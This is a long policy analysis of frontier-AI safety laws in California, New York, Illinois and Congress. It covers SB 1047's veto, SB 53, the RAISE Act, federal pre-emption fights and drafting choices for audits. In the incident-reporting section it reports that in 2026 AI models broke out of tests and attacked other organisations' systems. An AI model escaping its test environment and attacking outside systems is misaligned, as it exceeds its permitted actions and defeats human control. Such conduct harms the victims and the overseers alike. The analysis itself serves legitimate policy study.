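Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and over $100 million of computing to train. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

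Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for a third party to check. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

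The bill required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off their access. It also included whistleblower protections and a planning process for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

The Attorney General could sue for damages and for fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $1 billion, the fines could reach $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

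### The August amendments

The California Legislature's April print and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* together list at least nine rounds of amendments to the bill. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes the "positive safety determination" that an early version relied on. A developer could make this determination if it reasonably believed that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one.

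The most important changes came in mid-August, when the Assembly's fiscal committee passed the bill. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* groups them into five:

| Clause | Before August | After August |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about compliance | Possible perjury charges | Civil penalties only |
| Oversight body | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board inside an existing agency |
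| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| Adapting someone else's covered model | Counted as a developer above a computing threshold | Also had to spend more than $10 million |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or when danger is imminent |

The last change removed less than it may seem. The Attorney General could no longer fine a developer just for having a poor protocol, but could still ask a court to order the developer to obey the law. "Reasonable care" is also the ordinary standard in negligence cases, so a developer might well have owed it without the bill. But the bill listed what a court should consider, including how the developer's protocol compared with its competitors'.

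Many of the changes came from Anthropic. Wiener told reporters that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, though not everything it wanted. Anthropic had asked him to remove all enforcement before harm occurred. It then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing the bill.

Supporters of SB 1047 included the Center for AI Safety and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Elon Musk, who owns an AI developer, also backed it. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should write such rules. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, which made a veto less awkward for a Democratic governor. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the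 Senate 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that it picked out models by size and cost rather than actual risk. A small, specialised model might be as dangerous, he wrote, and the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted evidence-based rules that could keep up with the technology.

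In his veto message, Newsom was open to state regulation. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked the governor and said that the bill would have stifled innovation.

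The reasons a governor gives publicly for a veto may differ from the real ones, but readers can check Newsom's against the legislation he later signed.

### The working group

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group was led by Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Carnegie Endowment head Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. It published a draft for comment in March 2025 and a final report in June.

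The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a July hearing, quotes at length from a group that recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers even when a dangerous act breaks no law. The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about lung cancer.

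The group also said that transparency alone was not enough, because developers can disclose only what they know. It called third-party risk assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base". It regarded training computation as an easy first filter for deciding what a law should cover. It warned against general thresholds based on a company's size, since small firms such as DeepSeek can build powerful models.

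### SB 53 and the lost audits

Senator Scott Wiener's second bill, SB 53, dealt only with CalCompute and whistleblowers when the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025. He added the safety duties in July, within weeks of the report. His office presented them as a way to write into law promises that developers had already made.

The July version required a large developer to publish its own safety protocol, publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents within 15 days, but it did not require any particular level of safety. On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee added audits, a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that posed an imminent danger, and a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut its model down. The committee approved the amended bill 9 to 0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

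The audits would not have started until 2030. Staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They acknowledged that there were too few qualified auditors, but argued that a firm date would create demand for more. Developers had raised the same objection about the shortage of auditors against the EU's Code of Practice.

The audit clause lasted 51 days and was gone by the committee's next hearing on the bill, on 11 September. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists two new prints between the two hearings, on 2 and 5 September. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* places the removal in the amendments of Friday, 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis also puts the removal among recent amendments that had gone into print late the previous week.

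The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, so outside testers have none under this law. Staff wrote that the sponsor had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but did not record who had asked for each cut. The chair allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

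The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 59 to 7 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. There were no further amendments, so Newsom signed the 5 September text on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Clause | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as amended, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
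| Shutdown capability | Required | Required | Disclose whether it exists | Deleted |
| Liability for harm | Damages and fines if the state sues | Same, with a "reasonable care" standard | None | None |
| Enforcement before harm | Fines and court orders | Court orders; fines only if danger is imminent | Fines for breaking disclosure rules, up to $10 million | Same, up to $1 million |
| New state agency | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | None | None |
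| Third-party audits | None | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | Deleted |
| Safety framework | Filed with the state | Published with redactions | Published in detail | Published in less detail |
| Incident reporting | To the new division | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days; fewer incidents count |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious risks |
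| Customer checks by computing providers | Required | Required | None | None |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned | Planned | Planned |

The table omits one important duty in the finished law. A large developer must follow its own published framework and can be fined if it does not. Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said the bill was based on developers defining their own protocols, publishing them, and then having to comply.

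### New York's single bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California's working group was finishing its report. The bill required large developers to write safety protocols, gave them 72 hours to report an incident, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

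California committee staff also wrote that the bill included independent audits and whistleblower protection, and in July they called the audits perhaps its biggest difference from SB 53. But they cited an earlier print, so their description is weak evidence of what the legislature passed.

A New York governor can negotiate changes with a bill's sponsors after it has passed, then sign it on the understanding that the legislature will enact those changes in its next session. Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act in December 2025. The agreed version took most of its wording from SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The legislature enacted the changes in early 2026, with a start date of 1 January 2027.

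Two of the New York provisions are stronger than California's. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, although SB 53 had already set a precedent of 15 days. The deal also created an oversight office, which shows that a new regulator can survive a governor's review even though California lost its proposed regulator. New York put its office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervised powerful companies, whereas SB 1047's board would have been a new body with power over the rules themselves.

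California reached roughly the same result as New York, but only after a veto, an expert report and another year. New York's process was quicker but less public. Anyone can compare the July and September 2025 versions of California's bill line by line, while Hochul and the sponsors settled New York's changes in private talks.

### What the survivors have in common

Most of the surviving provisions require disclosure. Complying with them costs companies little, partly because they already publish similar documents. Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers were already doing. The provisions that did not survive include liability for harm, audits, and the power to stop a release.

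The provisions that survived and those that did not both bind only a few firms, so narrow coverage cannot explain the difference. SB 1047 covered very few developers and still failed. A high threshold may be necessary for a frontier-risk provision to survive, but the audit requirements failed even with one.

Cost is a better explanation, but it does not fit every case. Telling the public whether a company can shut down its own model costs almost nothing, yet that duty did not survive, and neither did protection for contractors who report dangers. Like the audits, both provisions would have given outsiders a better basis for challenging a developer's account of its own safety. The surviving duties mostly let the developer decide what counts as safe and which facts to publish.

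CalCompute survived every version for a different reason. Its costs fall on the state budget and its benefits go to universities and start-ups, which makes it client politics in Wilson's sense. The University of California supported the bill, and no company had a reason to fight CalCompute. The state estimated that the planning work would cost $2.5 million, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

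Incident reporting survived in both states, but California narrowed its definition of an incident. The July version of SB 53 counted theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as an incident in itself. The signed law counts theft of weights or loss of control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other organisations' systems, but nobody is known to have been hurt. On a plain reading, SB 53 did not require a report unless the models had also deceived their own developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would probably have required one if the escape had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, because its definition included models acting without a user's request and failures of technical controls.

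SB 53, which requires covered companies to follow their own frameworks, took effect in January 2026. The next month the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Fortune reported the group's claim that OpenAI had released a coding model the company itself had rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards its framework promised for such models. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute illustrates a weakness in the law's design, which lets companies write the rules they must follow and so gives them a reason to write vague ones that are hard to break.

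California legislators returned to audits in 2026, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a bill that would create a state commission on AI standards and safety and set rules for AI auditors. An established auditing profession would weaken the objection that there is nobody to do the audits.

### Rival explanations

SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in content, but much else also changed between 2024 and 2025. One governor's two decisions are not enough to determine why he vetoed the first bill and signed the second, though some explanations fit the record better than others.

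Company support is the most popular explanation for SB 53's success. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. Its support may have made it harder to claim that SB 53 would drive AI companies out of the state. Anthropic may also have influenced the text, since committee staff noted that it had recently proposed a $100 million revenue threshold like the one added in July. But its endorsement letter describes features added in September, so Anthropic wrote it after the audit requirement had been removed. The letter shows that a leading developer could accept the weakened bill, but it is unknown whether Anthropic would have endorsed the July version.

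Other companies and their associations remained critical. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as complying with California's rules. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, no special whistleblower rules for AI, and a focus on risky models instead of large companies. Newsom signed the bill with none of these changes. Lobbying may have contributed to the 2024 veto, but opposition from trade associations was not enough to produce a second one.

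Some letters in the Senate's final analysis of SB 53 refer to provisions that were not in the final bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objects to a $100 million threshold for computing costs. SB 1047 had such a threshold, but SB 53 used revenue. In another letter, supporters praise the Attorney General's power to update the definitions, a power that the September amendments had removed.

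The working group gave Newsom a reason to sign that he did not have in 2024, because rejecting SB 53 would have meant rejecting advice he had requested. The sponsors used this by matching the bill's main duties to passages in the group's report. The report's authority does not explain which clauses survived, because its advice could be ignored where it would have made the law more demanding. The report strongly favoured outside assessment, which the bill lost, and warned against thresholds based on company size, which the bill kept and raised.

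Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 mostly fail to explain why he signed SB 53. He had objected to SB 1047's focus on the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. He had called adaptability critical, yet SB 53 is harder to update. SB 1047 let an agency change the thresholds by regulation, while SB 53 only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. SB 53 does address his complaint about "stringent standards", since it sets none. Judging by what he signed, the burden on developers mattered more to him than the choice of threshold.

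The effect of election timing is harder to test. Newsom issued the veto five weeks before a presidential election and signed SB 53 in a year without one. He may have wanted to avoid a fight with technology companies and their investors in 2024. But he said in the veto message that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, so he was not avoiding AI regulation in general.

The threat of a federal override could have made a governor hesitate to sign a state AI law, or sign it to have a standard in place first. Newsom seems to have leaned towards the second view. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented the law as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. The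 threat did not stop either governor, though it may have made them prefer a version that Congress could copy.

The changes to SB 53 between July and September 2025 are the best evidence that content matters. Within eight weeks, the bill lost its audits, most of its maximum fine and part of its whistleblower protection. The governor, the working group's report and the distance to the next election were the same throughout, so slower-moving factors like these can't explain the cuts. Staff attributed the cuts to the opposition's concerns, and the opponents' letter thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements". No version of SB 53 with the audits reached Newsom, so nobody can say whether he would have vetoed it.

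## Pre-emption: bargaining over whether state rules may stand

In May 2025, weeks before Scott Wiener added safety duties to SB 53, the US House of Representatives voted to stop every state from enforcing such rules for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban, but Republicans in Congress and the White House have kept pursuing one. Federal politicians can therefore block a frontier-risk provision even after a state has enacted it.

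Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law. In *express pre-emption*, Congress says in a statute which state rules no longer apply. A *moratorium* bars states from enforcing rules on a subject for a set period, and Congress can impose one without writing any rules of its own. Under a *condition on federal funds*, a state can keep its law but loses the money if it does. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that such a condition is unlawful if the sum is so large that states have no real choice.

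The EU's AI Act similarly bars member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows it. But it replaced national rules with European ones, whereas the first American proposals offered almost nothing in place of the state rules they would have blocked.

### How the moratorium collapsed

The House moratorium covered state laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It was one provision in a very long budget bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had known.

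Republicans chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of 100 votes. Each clause of a budget bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of broadband grants. After the Senate official who reviews budget bills asked for changes, Cruz tied the condition to a new $500 million fund instead of the whole $42 billion programme. Democrats argued that the wording still put the larger sum at risk.

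Cruz then needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June they agreed on a five-year pause that spared state laws on children's online safety, deceptive practices, and people's names, voices and likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Almost any rule about chatbots burdens the companies that make them, so developers could have challenged most of the spared laws in court.

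Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying that Congress should not block the states before it had passed protections of its own. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. Cruz voted to remove his own clause.

The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium. After Blackburn withdrew her support, Cruz expected to lose, and senators who would have accepted the moratorium had no reason to go on record for it. The vote is better evidence that hardly any senators wanted to defend a ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had also written to Congress in protest, which made the issue more awkward for Republicans than complaints from safety groups alone would have.

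### The defence bill and the executive order

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language by November. This time they wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. President Trump publicly backed the idea, but leaders dropped it within weeks. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, crediting the outcome to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that "both sides are kind of dug in" and suggested that a compromise might leave states some areas to regulate.

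Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, because the power to pre-empt comes from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports this argument from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has contested each federal move since the order. The order instead set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, and asked two regulators to consider federal standards that might override state ones.

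It also directed White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres, and a state government's own purchase and use of AI. Those exemptions applied only to the future bill, so they did not protect a child safety law from a lawsuit by the task force.

In March 2026, the advisers recommended that Congress override state rules on how companies develop AI but leave in place general laws against fraud and harm to consumers or children, zoning laws, and rules on states' own use of AI.

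The lawsuits have settled little so far. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a case that Elon Musk's xAI had brought against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May, so the threat from the lawsuit may have achieved more than a judgment would have. Pressing legislators directly takes less effort than suing. In February the White House told Republican leaders in Utah that it opposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans, and the bill did not pass that session.

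A lawsuit claiming that SB 53 interferes with interstate commerce would face a higher legal barrier. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. Developers might do better by arguing that a duty to publish a safety framework violates their freedom of speech.

### Pre-emption as the price of audits

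In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined pre-emption with federal duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire licensed outside auditors. In return, the draft would pre-empt for three years any state law "specifically targeting" the development of AI models. General laws, court-made rules on compensation, and laws on the use of AI would stand.

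Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, and that it would have overridden a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

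The sponsors rewrote the June draft in seven weeks. The new bill, U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), overrides state duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risk, outside audits of that work, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the targeted laws as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Public Knowledge, a consumer technology group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

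The sponsors narrowed the pre-emption but made it permanent by leaving the three-year limit out of the new clause. If the federal duties later weaken, this trade will be worse than it looks now.

As written, those duties are much stronger than California's. The July bill requires the audits that Wiener gave up in September 2025. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed assessor who has access to unredacted records and reports at least every six months. Loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which is close to the power over releases that New York's governor removed from the RAISE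 Act.

Several clauses would let a future administration weaken the regime while the state laws stayed overridden:

- Trahan's summary says that officials may *increase* the size thresholds by rule. They could exempt companies without going back to Congress, but the summary mentions no power to lower the thresholds.
- State attorneys general can sue under the assessment rules, but they must stop if the US Attorney General brings a case over the same violations. A mild federal settlement could end a tougher state lawsuit.
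- Assessors judge a developer against "acceptable levels" of risk reduction, which the bill defines as enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer will usually be able to describe large benefits.

The June draft protected whistleblowers, including contractors, but the July bill does not. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* lists this omission among its objections. However, whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas where the bill overrides state law, so California's version would probably survive.

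Under the draft, states may not impose "new substantive obligations" in the three areas, and a court would have to decide whether "new" covers a duty already in force. A state law requiring a shutdown capability, or banning the release of a dangerous model, is not obviously about disclosure, audits or incident reports. On a plain reading, states could therefore still pass the strictest parts of SB 1047 but would lose the milder parts of SB 53. The sponsors surely did not intend that, and companies will notice it before any vote.

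The bill also binds the president by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Developers that dislike audits may still like the bill because it gives them a hearing and review by a judge.

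The House has not voted on the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still in committee in September. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

The Senate has made less progress. Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, spent the late summer on a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, let the government block an unsafe release, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a dispute over who would run the safety tests, in which Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September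 that the talks had stalled. Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Blackburn has her own bill, whose long title includes the aim of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the bill would make developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm to users. That is consistent with her 2025 objection to overriding the states before Congress had acted.

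### Whose rules got an exemption

| Proposal | Child safety | Fraud and deception | Likeness rights | State's own use of AI | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 (ten years) | General or criminal laws only | General or criminal laws only | General or criminal laws only | Not named | Blocked |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 (five years) | Spared, subject to the burden test | Spared, subject to the burden test | Spared, subject to the burden test | Not named | Blocked for states taking the money |
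| Executive order's plan for a bill, December 2025 | Spared | Not named | Not named | Spared | Not named |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 (three years) | Spared if about use | Spared if about use | Spared if about use | Spared if about use | Overridden; federal duties instead |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (no expiry) | Spared by name | Spared if about use | Spared if about use | Spared by name | Overridden in three areas; federal duties instead |

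Likeness rights are the clearest case of an interest that had a defender in the negotiations. The exemption for them appeared by name when Cruz needed the support of a senator from a state with a large music industry, and it disappeared when he no longer needed that senator's support. Child safety has had broader support, from parents' groups and politicians in both parties, and every proposal after the first made some allowance for it. Governors care about their states' own purchasing, and companies gain little by fighting them over it.

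State laws on catastrophic risk never got an exemption, partly because their champions were state legislators, who have no vote in Congress. No senator is known to have demanded protection for SB 53 or the RAISE Act in exchange for a vote in 2025, although Blackburn's defection protected both. A sponsor of a national AI law may also support safety rules and still have good reason to replace the state versions, because rules for the largest models would be the law's main subject. By July 2026 Trahan had obtained a provision for federal audits for the safety side, which may be worth more than an exemption if the bill passes.

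### One rule or fifty

White House officials, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argue that a patchwork of state laws costs too much to follow, especially for start-ups. That argument is much stronger for rules on hiring software or chatbots, which affect thousands of businesses, than for frontier rules, because the few very large companies that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind can meet both laws by following the stricter one. Yet the FRONTIER Act would override the frontier laws and leave states free to regulate use, so it would do little to reduce start-ups' compliance costs.

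Cruz and Trump also say that state rules would help China overtake American developers. This would be a serious objection to a law that delayed the training or release of models. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to publish a framework, and the leading companies kept releasing new models throughout the first year of SB 53.

The argument from interstate commerce is better. A model trained in one state reaches users in all of them, so California's legislature in effect makes rules for Texans who cannot vote it out. A large cyberattack would not stop at a state border, and only the federal government has classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. LawAI accepts much of this and wants a federal law that addresses the national security risks of the most advanced systems but does less damage to state laws.

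Opponents mostly object that pre-emption would remove state rules without replacing them. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said Americans wanted safeguards and "not a rules-free zone for Big Tech". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the ten-year moratorium far too blunt in a 2025 newspaper article and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. This objection was decisive against the moratorium, but it does not fully apply to the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and emergency powers. Critics of that bill have to argue about how strong the federal duties are and who could weaken them.

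State officials defend their laws as experiments, an idea that Justice Louis Brandeis made famous in 1932. The federal bills are good evidence for this defense, since Obernolte and Trahan adopted SB 53's basic design and computing threshold. Without California, there might have been no tested text to copy. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also places the June draft just after Illinois passed its frontier bill. This timing suggests that state laws push Congress to act, though a White House order on AI security came in the same weeks. A federal law that blocks further state experiments would also remove that pressure.

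### Election money and the Bores race

The same dispute moved into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), says it raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. The super PAC says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Meta set up separate groups for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which Carson helps lead and which backs candidates who favour safety rules.

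Alex Bores, the state Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan US House seat of the retiring Jerry Nadler. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary. Some of its ads attacked his past work for the data company Palantir, whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million.

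Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly (Strauss 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). More AI money was spent for Bores than against him, so one-sided spending does not explain his loss. The race was unusually prominent and had several well-known candidates, and there was no sign that AI was the main issue for most voters. One result cannot separate the effect of the ads from these other factors, so it is weak evidence that sponsoring a safety bill hurts a candidate.

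The spending may matter to legislators even if it changed no votes, and Bores warned that it would deter others. A state legislator's whole campaign often costs a small fraction of $7.6 million, and a sponsor in an obscure district can't be sure that friendly donors will step in as they did in Manhattan. But the attack also made Bores nationally known and brought in more money than it cost him. Such spending should therefore most deter sponsors who are unknown to donors on both sides, and those cases are the least likely to make the news.

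Nobody has measured the effect yet. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill with audits a month after Bores lost, but it also included pre-emption, which Leading the Future wants, so it provides little evidence about legislators who oppose the group. The 2027 state sessions will allow a better comparison between bills introduced in states where these groups spent heavily and bills introduced in states where they did not.

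## Drafting, championing and defending a frontier-risk provision

In May 2026 Illinois legislators passed the kind of audit clause that California and New York had both dropped. The three states' frontier laws are otherwise very similar, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so Illinois is a useful case for anyone drafting another. From January 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks, and then to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

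Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original RAISE Act required a similar yearly audit and that the 2026 amendments removed it.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Illinois bill had been idle for a year when its sponsors filed the first amendment on 11 May, and that they filed three more by 21 May. The House passed the amended bill 110 to 0 on 27 May. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, had complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Within a week the sponsor filed new text, and by the Senate vote the bill specified who could do the audits. Curran later signed on as a co-sponsor. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that the amendments also moved a 2027 deadline to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits.

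Opponents said there were no certified auditors and no agreed methods, much as opponents had in Brussels. Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the House, said in Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that legal staff and a group of legislators had looked into it, and that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. Any of these factors, or the alarm about AI-assisted hacking that spring, could have made the difference.

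### Thresholds, company practice and later detail

A threshold that binds few firms is the drafting choice with the most supporting cases. The EU adopted one at 10^25 FLOP, and all three state laws include one, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which also had one. Thresholds also become harder to defend as the industry grows. Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of AI start-ups, objected in Illinois that $500 million in revenue is "actually not that much money". A drafter can answer this objection by letting an official raise or lower the threshold, though California's sponsor had to drop a similar power.

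Several cases also support writing existing company practice into law. Duties to publish a safety framework survived in all three states, and the EU's Code of Practice kept the risks that large developers already assessed. A company that already publishes a framework loses little when the law requires one, and it may gain if rivals have to catch up. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach on its merits, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

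The drawback is that the companies wrote the practice. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives an example of the vague language in some frameworks: "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find a company in breach of that. The statute can reduce this problem by naming the practice, for example "test each model for help with biological weapons before release", instead of telling the company to follow its own document.

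It is harder to decide whether to leave detail to a later instrument, because the EU's Code arrived in time but its technical standards did not. The safest division is probably to put in the article whatever opponents would most like to remove and whatever will not go out of date. For an audit, this includes the auditor's independence, what the auditor may see, who receives the full report, and what happens if the company refuses. Test methods can be left to a code. The AI Act's negotiators left independent evaluation out of Article 55, and the Code's drafters then had to bargain over it with the developers.

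A fallback clause sets the rules that apply if a later instrument, such as a technical standard, never arrives. The AI Act let the Commission write its own specifications if the standards were late, but lawmakers postponed the duties instead. An automatic fallback would take effect without anyone having to decide: "If the agency has approved no standard by 1 January 2028, auditors shall apply the tests in Schedule 1." The support for this is theoretical, since none of the laws examined here relied on such a clause. Legislators would also have to write the schedule themselves, which they were trying to avoid.

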